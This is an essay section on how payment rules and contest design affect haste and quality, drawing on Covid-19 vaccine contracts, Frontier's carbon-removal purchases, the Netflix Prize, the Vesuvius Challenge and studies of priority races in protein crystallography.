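### Covid-19 and payment on approval

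In June 2020 Gavi launched a Covid-19 fund, the COVAX AMC, with some of the same donors, according to Devex's *Gavi launches tool to ensure equitable access to coronavirus vaccine*. Despite the fund's name, Gavi negotiated with each manufacturer separately instead of offering one set of terms to all.

Rich countries were signing their own deals, which divided the risk of failure in different ways. In July the United States agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech for $1.95 billion, with payment due only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered it. Pfizer took no American money for development, though BioNTech received German funding. The deal was pull funding with a safety condition, much like the pneumococcal AMC.

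Moderna received both kinds of support. The US government committed up to $955 million to develop and test its vaccine, then agreed in August to pay up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses. The second sum included incentive payments for timely delivery.

Paying before approval shifts the cost of failure to the public. In 2020 governments did this partly so that companies could manufacture doses during the trials and throw them away if the results were bad. This saved months without shortening any trial. Companies could race without cutting corners because they still needed authorisation to distribute the doses they had been paid to make.

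A buyer that pays in advance may struggle to get its money back. Gavi paid Novavax nearly $700 million upfront for a vaccine that reached the market late, when demand had fallen. The two went to arbitration and settled in 2024 for up to $475 million in payments and credits to Gavi. Under the terms of the pneumococcal commitment, Novavax would have earned the money only as it supplied doses.

### The September pledge

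By late summer 2020 President Trump was suggesting that a vaccine might be ready before the November election, and many Americans feared that the FDA would approve one too early. On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly promised to seek approval only after a large trial designed to meet expert regulators' requirements had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

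The pledge had no penalty and added little to what the FDA already required. It would have mattered mainly if the FDA had lowered its standards, because a company that took advantage of this would have had to break a promise it made publicly alongside its rivals. The agreement to slow down in the two-team illustration had no such deterrent.

The same day, news emerged that AstraZeneca had paused its trials because a British volunteer had developed a serious neurological illness. Its American trial did not resume until late October, while Pfizer's and Moderna's trials continued. AstraZeneca accepted the delay, although independent safety monitors and regulators would have made it hard to refuse.

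The FDA's rules had a more visible effect. In October, despite resistance from the White House, it published guidance asking for safety data on half the volunteers for at least two months after their last dose. Pfizer's chief executive had said the company might know by the end of October whether its vaccine worked. He then announced that Pfizer would not apply for authorisation before the third week of November, because it needed the safety data. It applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks later.

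### Sputnik V

Russia's regulator, by contrast, approved a vaccine before the large trial of whether it worked had begun. The health ministry registered Sputnik V, developed by the state-run Gamaleya institute, on 11 August 2020 after tests on 76 people. The large trial began in September.

The payoff gap was largely national prestige, and no purchase contract explains the hurry. A Russian sovereign wealth fund financed the vaccine, and the fund's head compared the achievement to the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which gave the vaccine its name. The same state owned the developer, supplied the money and decided on approval, so the safety condition depended on the government's willingness to delay its own success.

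Interim results published in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%. Outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data and asked to see the full records. If the figure was right, Russia's gamble succeeded, but the ministry could not have known in August that it would. The decision also gave foreign regulators and patients a lasting reason for distrust. Neither WHO nor the European Medicines Agency approved Sputnik V during the pandemic.

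### What protected people

Regulators probably did the most to prevent corner-cutting. The FDA's guidance changed the timing of Pfizer's application, and Russia's early registration of a vaccine shows how much could depend on who made the decision. Payment on approval gave companies a financial reason to satisfy the regulator but added no further standard. Under its contract, Pfizer would have received just as much if its vaccine had been authorised on weak evidence.

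Reputation probably encouraged care too, especially at large companies that had other medicines to sell. Its effect is hard to separate from that of regulation, because a company's reputation with doctors depends partly on passing strict reviews. Fear of lawsuits encouraged care less than usual, because American emergency law protected vaccine makers from most claims, except those for wilful misconduct.

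Approval also could not catch a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder caused by the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Doctors recognised it only after millions of people had received them. Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers are too small to find such rare effects reliably, however carefully a company runs them. A sponsor that wants protection against these effects has to keep monitoring the product and be able to stop buying it.

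### Frontier's carbon-removal commitment

The pneumococcal AMC has inspired other schemes, including proposals for AI safety products. The largest imitation outside medicine is Frontier, which Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched in April 2022. They promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and other companies have since raised the total above $1 billion.

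Frontier has no single price or fixed formula for sharing the money. It pays young companies small sums in advance (push funding) and signs larger contracts with more developed companies, which it pays only for tonnes delivered.

| Supplier | Method | Contract | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charm Industrial, 2023 | Turns plant waste into oil and injects it underground | $53 million for 112,000 tonnes | $473 |
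| Lithos Carbon, 2023 | Spreads crushed rock on farmland | $57.1 million for 154,240 tonnes | $370 |
| Vaulted Deep, 2024 | Injects organic waste underground | $58.3 million for 152,480 tonnes | $382 |

Several suppliers can succeed at once, so none has to beat the others. The greater danger is that they will overstate how much carbon they have removed. Charm can weigh its oil and measure the carbon in it before injection, then subtract the emissions from collecting and processing the plants. Removal is harder for Lithos to measure because its rock reacts with carbon dioxide over months or years, and water carries the dissolved carbon through soil and rivers towards the sea. Soil samples show how much rock has dissolved, but Lithos has to estimate how much carbon escapes later.

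Frontier worked with the non-profit CarbonPlan on a framework that lists the uncertainties in each method and the confidence that current measurements allow. Frontier also requires suppliers to measure and verify their results before it pays for delivered tonnes. Verification can catch a false weight or a missing sample more easily than an optimistic assumption about what happens downstream.

By 2025 Frontier had signed contracts for more than a million tonnes of carbon removal but had received only a small fraction of that amount. Its main contracts run towards 2030, so as of 2026 most of the deliveries are still to come, as are most of the hard decisions about what to count. A supplier paid by the tonne gains from a high estimate, and a buyer that wants to report progress on its climate goals may not object to one. Overestimates are also hard to detect because nobody can see that a tonne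 of carbon dioxide is still in the air, whereas parents and doctors may notice when a vaccine fails.

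## The Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge

Frontier has to estimate how much carbon some of its suppliers remove, but Netflix could measure its contestants' results exactly. It launched its prize in 2006, when it rented out DVDs by post. Contestants predicted how customers had rated films, and a computer compared the predictions with ratings that Netflix had withheld.

The Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge, a later contest to read carbonised Roman scrolls, paid for partial progress on condition that winners explained their methods to everyone, including their rivals. Unlike Harrison, these contestants knew the terms before they entered and could turn down the interim money if they preferred to keep their methods secret.

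### The rules of the Netflix Prize

Netflix (2006) offered $1 million for predictions at least 10% more accurate than those of its own system, Cinematch. It gave contestants more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 480,000 anonymous customers, and asked them to predict another 2.8 million. To measure a team's error, Netflix squared the difference between each predicted and actual rating, averaged the squares and took the square root. Cinematch scored 0.9525, and a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

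Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year to the team with the best score, if that score beat the previous year's best by at least 1%. A winner of either prize had to describe its method in enough detail for another specialist to reproduce the results. Netflix published the description but not the source code. Winners kept their rights and gave Netflix a non-exclusive licence. Other teams did not have to disclose anything.

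A public leaderboard showed every team's score on part of the withheld ratings. Netflix awarded the prizes based on secret scores on the rest, so a team could not win just by adjusting its predictions until its public score rose. Netflix also scored each team at most once a day, because frequent scores would have revealed too much about the withheld ratings, according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, an account by three contestants and a Netflix manager (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009).

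The first entry to reach the 10% target started a 30-day "last call", after which the team with the best score would win. This removed most of the advantage of reaching the target first and gave rivals a month's warning that they were about to lose.

### When the teams shared and when they held back

Contestants shared more than the rules required, exchanging ideas and even code on an online forum. One entrant, Brandyn Webb, who used the name Simon Funk, reached fourth place and then described his method in detail on his website. The method, matrix factorisation, gives each film and each customer a set of numbers and combines them to predict a rating. It became the leading technique in the contest, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010).

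The disclosure rule let a newcomer, Joseph Sill, catch up, though not quickly. He joined in 2008, almost two years after the start, and used the paper by BellKor, the first Progress Prize winner, as a guide. BellKor, a team from AT&T Labs, had blended more than 100 models but suggested in the paper that a dozen might be enough. Sill found that BellKor and other teams had omitted details from their papers that decided whether a model worked, and working them out sometimes took him weeks.

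Teams were more secretive near a deadline. In the autumn of 2007 BellKor had a comfortable lead and was saving its best entry "for a rainy day", as Bell and colleagues put it. About a day before the first Progress Prize closed, two lower-ranked teams merged and jumped to second place, so BellKor submitted its saved entry. Its two closest remaining rivals then merged and tied with it. BellKor won with its last submission, an improvement of 8.43% against 8.38%.

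Netflix had given every team a sample of ratings to test its system on privately, so BellKor could hold back an entry and still know roughly how good it was. The leaderboard showed only what teams chose to submit, so it sometimes understated what they could do.

The same pattern returned in 2009. When a coalition that included BellKor passed 10% and started the last call, coalition member Yehuda Koren told IEEE Spectrum that the team would reveal its latest methods "if and when we win".

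### How rivals became partners

Progress slowed after the first year. By May 2009 BellKor and its partners had reached a 9.63% improvement, and further gains were tiny. Teams found they could gain accuracy fastest by combining their predictions with a rival's. Chris Volinsky of BellKor, quoted by Techdirt, said that blending works well only when the models "approach the problem differently".

A group called the Grand Prize Team turned this into a contract. Its founders would keep a third of the $1 million and divide the rest among newcomers in proportion to how much each improved the team's score. The team was 0.0092 short of the target when it started, so an improvement of 0.0001 was worth roughly $7,000. Sill, who had been unable to reach the top 40, sent the team his code for blending models, which improved its score by more than 0.001.

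The contract created a shared reward inside a winner-take-all prize. It also encouraged original work, because copying a model the team already had would earn nothing. Yaser Abu-Mostafa used a similar rule in his machine-learning course at the California Institute of Technology. He graded student teams on how much their model improved the class's combined prediction, which gave them a reason to try less popular methods.

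Teams that merged shared knowledge with each other but not with anyone else. By the last month, most of the leading teams had joined one of two coalitions, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos or The Ensemble. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos combined three former rivals, according to Internet News' *Three Years Later, Netflix Issues $1m Reward* (2009). Sill's team had joined The Ensemble.

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final entry on 26 July 2009, 24 minutes before the contest closed, according to an announcement reprinted by ecoustics. The Ensemble submitted its own 20 minutes later. Both scored 0.8567 on the hidden ratings, a 10.06% improvement. The rules gave a tie to the earlier entry, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos received $1 million and The Ensemble received nothing. The gap in payoff was very large for so small a difference in the work, but the prospect of it had driven rivals to cooperate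 as well as compete.

### Customers in the released data

Netflix had removed customers' names, replaced their account numbers with random ones and altered some ratings and dates. Within weeks of the launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that these precautions were too weak, because few people rate the same set of films at the same times. Someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks, could pick out that customer's record 99% of the time. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb and identified two Netflix customers with high confidence. A person's full viewing history can suggest political opinions or a sexual orientation that they have never made public.

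Netflix still announced a sequel in September 2009. According to Digital Trends, it planned to pay $500,000 to the leader after six months and another $500,000 after 18, and to release demographic information about customers. A critic quoted in Techdirt's *Netflix $1 Million Award Shows The Value Of Collaboration* called the plan irresponsible because age, sex and postcode alone would narrow many records to a few hundred people at most. Customers sued that December, and the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns. Netflix cancelled the sequel in March 2010 and settled the lawsuit.

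This harm came from giving the data to anyone who registered, which an open contest of this kind needs, and not from the rule that made winners publish their methods. The customers bore the risk, although they had not entered the contest. Netflix could have asked privacy researchers to test the data first, or let contestants run their programs on its own computers without seeing the records, but these steps would have slowed the launch or made entry harder.

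### The winning system that Netflix did not use

Netflix adopted two methods from the first Progress Prize, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network, after adapting them to handle billions of ratings. When it announced the winner, Netflix confirmed that work from both Progress Prizes had already improved its recommendations. But it never used the complete winning system. Two of its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work. By then many customers were streaming films instead of ordering DVDs, and predicting star ratings mattered less.

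The contest had rewarded only accuracy, so teams had no reason to keep their systems simple. Bell and colleagues, who were members of BellKor, wrote in 2009 that a few well-chosen methods could make an excellent system, and that adding many more was useful mainly for winning competitions.

The first $50,000 prize thus bought most of the improvement and the parts that Netflix used, while the $1 million bought the last percentage point or two. Netflix may still have needed to offer the $1 million, because the grand prize attracted publicity and more than 50,000 contestants, and BellKor might never have entered for $50,000 alone.

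### Reading scrolls without opening them

The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE buried a library at Herculaneum and turned its papyrus scrolls to charcoal, so they crumble if anyone tries to unroll them. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, had spent years developing ways to read such scrolls from X-ray scans. In March 2023 he and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, launched the Vesuvius Challenge.

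Contestants first had to trace the crushed layers of papyrus through the scan and flatten them on a computer, which the organisers call segmentation. Then they had to find the ink, which is made of carbon and barely shows up against carbonised papyrus. The main prize was $700,000 for the first team to reveal four passages by the end of the year.

### How small prizes fed into the 2023 grand prize

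The organisers paid for many smaller steps first. According to the awards list of the Vesuvius Challenge, they gave $10,000 for open-source tools in April, $100,000 for detecting ink on detached fragments in July, and $60,000 for the first ink and letters found inside a scroll in October. They said the open-source awards were meant to "increase the probability the Grand Prize gets awarded". Other awards were for tools to help the project's own staff, who traced papyrus layers for all contestants to use. The organisers were therefore paying for shared tools as well as rewarding individual success.

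One discovery shows how the steps connected. Casey Handmer, a contestant, stared at flattened images until he noticed that the ink had a faint texture like cracked mud, and he told the other contestants. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a program to recognise the texture and found the first letters. Youssef Nader, who came second for that prize, combined the texture with what contestants had learned from the fragments. Understanding AI's *A volcano scorched hundreds of Roman scrolls* describes how he trained a model on unlabelled scroll images and then refined it with labelled images of fragments.

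Farritor and Nader then joined Julian Schilliger, who had won three earlier prizes for segmentation software, and together they won the grand prize. EduceLab's *Vesuvius Challenge grand prize winners announced* records the earlier wins of all three. Three other teams received $50,000 each. Sean Johnson, a member of one of those teams, had won $1,000 in November for labelling the ink texture.

Publishing their work did not stop Farritor, Nader and Schilliger from winning. Their rivals had about 11 weeks after the October award to use the published methods, and still produced less readable text. But the three may have won because they were the most skilled and had a head start, in which case they would also have done well if every team had kept its methods secret. The organisers did not run a second contest without small prizes, so nobody can say how much sooner the result came because teams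 shared their methods.

### Prizes and results from 2024 to 2026

After 2023 the organisers shifted the money towards interim payments. Vesuvius Challenge's *2024 Prizes* (2024) lists $100,000 for reading 90% of each of four scrolls and $350,000 in monthly awards.

| Year | Main goal | Interim and smaller prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four passages: $700,000, plus $150,000 for runners-up | Open-source tools, ink on fragments, first letters | Contestants read about 5% of one scroll |
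| 2024 | 90% of four scrolls: $100,000 | About $280,000 in monthly awards, and $60,000 for faster segmentation | Nobody won the main prize |
| 2025 | None awarded | $60,000 for the first title of a sealed scroll, and small open-source awards | Contestants and staff had unwrapped about 70% of another scroll |
| 2026 | One complete scroll by June 2027: $1 million for the top four entries | $200,000 for detecting papyrus surfaces, $50,000 for first letters in each new scroll, and monthly awards | The project unwrapped and read a sealed scroll, and contestants found first letters in five more |

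The 2024 result is a reason not to rely on small payments alone, but the goal was also far harder than in 2023 and the main prize was a seventh of the size. The tools that contestants published that year remained available. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) says that a sealed scroll can now be read, and that the harder task is to do it automatically for every scroll. The new grand prize allows at most eight hours of human input.

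They also raised the monthly awards, and the best open-source contribution each month now earns a guaranteed $20,000. In July 2026 the organisers reviewed 58 submissions and awarded 13 of them a total of $33,500, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *$33.5K awarded in July*. By November the contest had paid out $2,199,250 in total.

The Vesuvius Challenge's 2026 rules, in *Open Prizes*, set different disclosure times for different prizes. The monthly awards favour tools that contestants release early, because others are then more likely to use them. Contestants for the larger prizes can keep their code private until they accept the money, and must not announce a discovery before the organisers do. Winners of the grand prize must then publish their code and training data. This is much more than the written description that Netflix required, and should save later contestants the weeks that Sill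 spent guessing at missing details.

The rules also guard against a form of corner-cutting peculiar to this contest. A program that has learned what Greek letters look like can output them where there is no ink, and a contestant in a hurry might not check. Contestants must explain how they ruled this out and test their method on text that is already known. The organisers, who write that they would "rather be slow than wrong", then try to reproduce the result, and independent papyrologists judge the letters. If two teams qualify, the one that submitted first wins, however long the checks take. This rewards speed, but the checks should prevent a false passage from earning anything.

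Sharing can also leave the person who did the groundwork with a small part of the reward. In September and October 2026, Domenico Russo received $5,000 for each of two versions of an ink-detection model. By October, most entries for the $50,000 first-letters prizes used the newer version.

### An experiment on sharing during a contest

Boudreau and Lakhani published the full results of their bioinformatics experiment in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2014). The experiment compares sharing with secrecy more directly than either prize can. The 733 participants were members of TopCoder, a site for programming contests. They had two weeks to write a program that quickly and accurately identified the parts of a large set of genetic sequences.

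Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups of similar skill. In one group, nobody saw anyone else's code until the end. In another, every submission became visible to the whole group immediately. The third group worked in secret for a week and then shared everything. In all three groups, participants could see the scores of others in their own group.

| | Sharing only at the end | Sharing from the second week | Sharing throughout |
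|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Immediate sharing reduced entry and effort. Participants submitted about three programs each, compared with seven under secrecy, and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. They tried fewer approaches and concentrated on those already scoring well. Thirty of the 33 participants looked at other people's code, opening 34 submissions each on average. Yet their best program was far better than the best one written in secret.

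Effort probably fell less than submissions did. A contestant who can read a good solution needs fewer trials, and one who fears being copied may wait before submitting. The smaller first prize under immediate sharing may also have kept some contestants away. The best entry earned $500 a week under secrecy but $250 under immediate sharing, where the other half of the money went to people whose code the leaders said they had used.

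Also, only one group worked under each rule, so a single brilliant or lazy contestant could have changed the result. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalizing from the better results under sharing. In this task, contestants could improve a program step by step and see at once whether a change had helped. On a task where the popular approach is a dead end, a group that copies its leaders could do worse than one whose members work alone.

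### Paying for progress without sharing

The Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge both combined interim payments with disclosure, so their results cannot show the effect of the payments alone. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) studies such payments in contests where players saw one another's scores but did not have to reveal their methods.

In their theory, shifting prize money to an interim prize brings in some effort early and loses some later, as an example with invented numbers shows. A contestant can make two attempts, one after the other. Each has a 10% chance of producing a winning entry and a 50% chance of being good enough for an interim prize, which only the first attempt can win. If a $100 prize goes entirely to the final winner, each attempt is worth $10, so a contestant whose attempts cost $12 each will not start. If the sponsor instead offers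 $30 for the interim prize and $70 for the final one, the first attempt is worth $15 + $7 = $22, and that contestant makes it. But a second attempt is then worth only $7, so a contestant whose attempts cost $8 each, who would have made two under the single prize, stops after one.

To see which effect is larger, Lemus and Marshall fitted a model to 57 contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. They used it to simulate other ways of dividing the same budget and compared these with a single prize for the leader at the end.

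| How the sponsor divides the money | Submissions, if tailored to each contest | Best score, in standard deviations | Submissions, if the same terms apply to every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prizes, halfway and at the end | +13% | +0.017 | +13% |
| Six prizes at equal intervals | +31% | +0.039 | +30% |
| Everything to the first to reach a milestone | +31% | +0.040 | −85% |
| One milestone prize and one final prize | +37% | +0.047 | +8% |

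Submissions increase a lot, but the best score improves only a little. According to Lemus and Marshall, a sponsor using a well-designed split could match the results of a single final prize for about half the budget. The last column shows the danger of milestones. A sponsor who doesn't know how hard the problem is may set the milestone too low, and contestants will stop once somebody has reached it. Prizes for whoever is leading on a fixed date avoid this.

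They then ran 81 small contests for 405 students, each with $100 in prizes. When $30 went to the first student to reach a milestone and $70 to the final leader, the winning entry's error was 0.054 lower, compared with an average of 0.174. Paying $30 to the leader two days before the end made no clear difference to this error. Neither split clearly changed the total number of submissions, but both led students to put in effort earlier.

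These results are inconclusive. Lemus and Marshall cite a laboratory study by Klein and Schmutzler in which a single final prize produced 41% more effort than a split one. Their own model covers only the ten best players in each contest and assumes that nobody holds back a good entry. They found no sign of holding back in the Kaggle data, but BellKor held back a good entry in 2007. The model also leaves out the effect of requiring interim winners to publish, which could cancel the benefit of an interim prize if it discourages people from competing for it.

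### When forced sharing is worth its cost

Sharing during a contest seems to improve the best entry when contestants can build on one another's work, but it also seems to reduce the number of people and ideas in the contest. Losing ideas matters more than losing effort, because contestants working in secret spend much of their effort repeating what others have done. The Netflix coalitions gained accuracy because their members had developed different models, and they would have had less to combine if every team had worked from the same code since the first week.

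This favours delaying disclosure. The TopCoder group that shared only in the second week had almost as many entrants and approaches as the secret group, and its best program was better, although one group is weak evidence. The Netflix Prize similarly required disclosure only once a year, and only from the winner. A sponsor who already knows which approach works, as the Vesuvius organisers largely did by 2026, loses less variety by asking for code every month and so has more reason to do it.

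An interim payment rarely matches what a secret might be worth. A Vesuvius contestant who accepts $20,000 for a tool must share it with rivals competing for $800,000. The contestant loses money on average if this lowers their chance of first place by more than 2.5 percentage points. For the Netflix Prize, the threshold was five points. Contestants published anyway, probably because they also gained reputation, help from others and invitations to join stronger teams. Companies that plan to sell the result may disclose much less in return for interim prizes, because publishing a method can lose them customers as well as the prize.

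Neither contest required losing teams to publish what had failed. In the theory of hidden contests, everyone can give up after learning that rivals have failed, so the lack of this requirement may have kept some people working. It also meant that teams could repeat one another's mistakes, and a sponsor who wants to prevent that has to pay separately for reports of failure.

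## Competition to publish protein structures first

The winners of the Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge had to publish their methods to collect their prize money. Academic scientists mostly publish for credit, and the first to publish a discovery gets most of it. This rule, called priority, has caused disputes from Newton and Leibniz's over calculus to those in 2026 over AI-produced proofs. It works much like a prize for the first to reach a goal, except that no sponsor announces the reward. Editors, readers and employers decide how much credit the runner-up gets.

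It is usually hard to tell whether scientists hurried or whether their work suffered. But structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, has a shared database that records both dates and quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this database to estimate how much quality scientists give up when they race.

### Dates and quality scores in the Protein Data Bank

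Most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography. A team grows crystals of a protein, which takes trial, error and luck, and then directs X-rays at them. The team uses the resulting pattern of spots to build a computer model of where the protein's atoms are. A team with more time can grow better crystals and fit the model more closely to the data.

Journals require teams to deposit the finished model in the Protein Data Bank before publication. Teams also report when they collected their X-ray data. The time between data collection and deposit shows roughly how long a team spent on the model and the paper, but it leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

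The database checks every model with the same software. One score measures how detailed the X-ray data are. Another measures how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it, and a third counts implausible angles in the protein's backbone. Scientists can't alter these scores, which don't depend on the protein's importance. Hill and Stein combined them into one index.

Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated which proteins would attract it. They used facts known before anyone had solved a structure, such as the type of protein, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but they separated sought-after proteins from obscure ones. In Hill and Stein's theory, a sought-after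 protein attracts more teams, and each team stops work sooner because it fears another will publish first.

### Faster work and lower quality

University and company laboratories produced 16,215 of the structures in the study, each the first for its protein. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. At the 10th percentile, about 6% of proteins were the subject of a race, meaning that two teams had finished a structure before either structure became public. The share was nearly four percentage points higher at the 90th percentile.

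Teams finished the sought-after structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile if the scores followed a bell curve. Drug designers need fairly detailed structures, and about 35% of the structures from university and company laboratories missed a proposed cut-off for that use.

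To account for the possibility that careless scientists prefer famous proteins, Hill and Stein compared projects under the same laboratory head. The sought-after structures were still about half a standard deviation worse, but the difference in time shrank to about six weeks and could have been due to chance.

### The comparison with structural-genomics groups

Sought-after proteins may also be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size does not capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of proteins and releasing the results. These groups publish papers about few of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. If sought-after proteins are harder to solve, these groups' structures of them should also be of lower quality.

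The last two rows compare sought-after proteins with less sought-after ones, using Hill and Stein's estimates.

| | University and company laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% | 64 points |
| Change in time spent | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Change in quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

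The quality of the groups' structures also fell on sought-after proteins, but by less. Hill and Stein subtract this decline and attribute the remaining drop, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the groups may race a little too. But it would be too high if the groups avoided the hardest of the sought-after proteins. The groups' structures were smaller on average, and adjusting for size may not remove every difference in difficulty.

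Teams in actual races finished about five months sooner than other teams, but their structures were of almost the same quality, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein argue that scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of competition. They therefore compared human proteins with proteins from other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were 0.2 standard deviations worse.

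If the extra races caused that whole difference, raising the chance of a race from zero to 100% would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausibly large. Either recorded races include very little of the competition that scientists fear, or structures of human proteins are worse partly for some other reason.

A survey experiment supports the first explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told it would suit a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% among those told it would suit a middling one. Both figures are far above the share of proteins with a recorded race, although the database omits rivals who gave up early.

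In a second question, Hill and Stein randomly told respondents that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the other group. They also scored 3.4% lower on a list of planned checks that included repeating key experiments and proofreading. More than 8,000 scientists across several fields gave broadly similar answers. Because of the random assignment, this is the clearest evidence that expected competition causes haste, but the answers show only what people say they would do, and the reduction in checks was small.

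### The cost of repeating the work

Other scientists often solve a low-quality structure again. Their later versions close about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. The second team usually needs new crystals and new data, so it pays most of the original cost again.

Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which repeats they count. This assumes a cost of about $120,000 per structure, and the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if that cost is varied up and down. By comparison, the American programme that created many of the structural-genomics groups cost nearly $1 billion.

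These totals assume that racing caused every repeat, but scientists would have redone some structures anyway as their equipment got better. The lower figures are more credible because they include only repeats that brought a full improvement, while the upper figures also include repeats that did not improve quality.

Scientists can replace a poor structure with more money and time, but the loss of the Dole race's missing crews was permanent. People may also take more care when a mistake could kill someone. The protein data are good evidence that fear of a rival can reduce the quality of routine work, but weaker evidence that it makes people neglect physical danger.

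### How much credit the second team receives

In theory, the incentive to hurry depends on the gap in payoff between finishing first and finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this gap in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. They counted a race only if the second team had deposited its structure before the first team's became public. The database keeps deposits confidential until publication, so the second team had finished its work without seeing the winner's.

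In one such race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team did. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's, which appeared in a specialist journal.

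On average, the second team's paper received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's total. It was also about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The rewards in this field are therefore closer to being shared than to winner-take-all.

Most of the difference in citations came from where the papers were published. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the second received 16% fewer citations than the first, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Leading journals rarely accepted a paper once a rival's had come out. When the second team's paper did appear in a journal such as *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, the journal was usually already reviewing it when the winner's structure became public.

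The split of citations understates how much more winning teams gained. Over the next five years, junior scientists on losing teams received 34% fewer citations to their other work than those on winning teams, and were 12% less likely to publish any other paper in the life sciences. The sample also leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything. Being first did not always bring more credit, though, since a little-known team that beat a prominent one received only 46% of the pair's citations.

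### Why an exaggerated gap can still cause haste

Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if they had just finished a very promising project. They compared the answers with the whole database and with the recorded races most similar to the hypothetical one.

| | All records | Most similar records | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
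| Chance that the second team still publishes | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Loss of citations for the second team | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Only 9% of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and those most worried about rivals may have been the most likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of rivals whose work overlapped with theirs in ways the database does not record. But the differences are large, and respondents expected a loss of citations about four times the actual loss in similar races.

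A scientist has to decide when to stop checking before she knows how many citations she would lose by coming second, so her haste depends on the loss she expects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a winning paper would get 100 citations. Another month of checks would earn it four more, but would raise the chance of losing the race by ten percentage points. If she expects to lose 59 citations by coming second, the added risk reduces her expected citations by 5.9, which is more than the four she would gain, so she submits the paper now. If she expects to lose 21, the reduction is only 2.1, so she does the checks.

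Likewise, a sponsor who divides a purse more evenly to discourage racing will achieve little if contestants still believe that second place is worth nothing. Publishing what past runners-up received might reduce haste at almost no cost, though Hill and Stein did not test this.

### Journals that accept the second paper

Some journals have tried to narrow the gap through "scoop protection", which means not rejecting a paper because a rival's came out first. In 2017 *eLife*'s editors wrote that they had always judged papers this way, and that "being first should never take priority over doing it right". *PLOS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would consider papers that confirmed or extended a recently published study. *Nature Communications*' "Strength in numbers" (2020) promised that the journal's editors would disregard competing work published while a paper was under review or revision.

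The *Nature Communications* policy takes effect when a team submits its paper, so it protects the team during review but gives it no extra time to check its work beforehand. It may even encourage teams to submit early to get the protection. The *PLOS Biology* policy also covers a team that is still working when its rival publishes, giving that team more reason to finish properly.

Hill and Stein's results suggest that such policies could remove much of the citation gap if the most prestigious journals adopted them. Such a policy at a less prestigious journal helps less, because the second team still loses its chance at *Science*, which asks reviewers to judge a paper's novelty. One publisher shared its data with Hill and Stein only anonymously, because it did not want public evidence that it published papers by teams that had come second.

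In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan used a computer simulation in which scientists chose how much data to collect for each study. A larger sample gave a more reliable answer but took longer, so a rival was more likely to publish first. Successful strategies spread through the population over time. When being first brought large rewards, the population moved towards small, unreliable studies. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) found that competing players gathered less information before answering.

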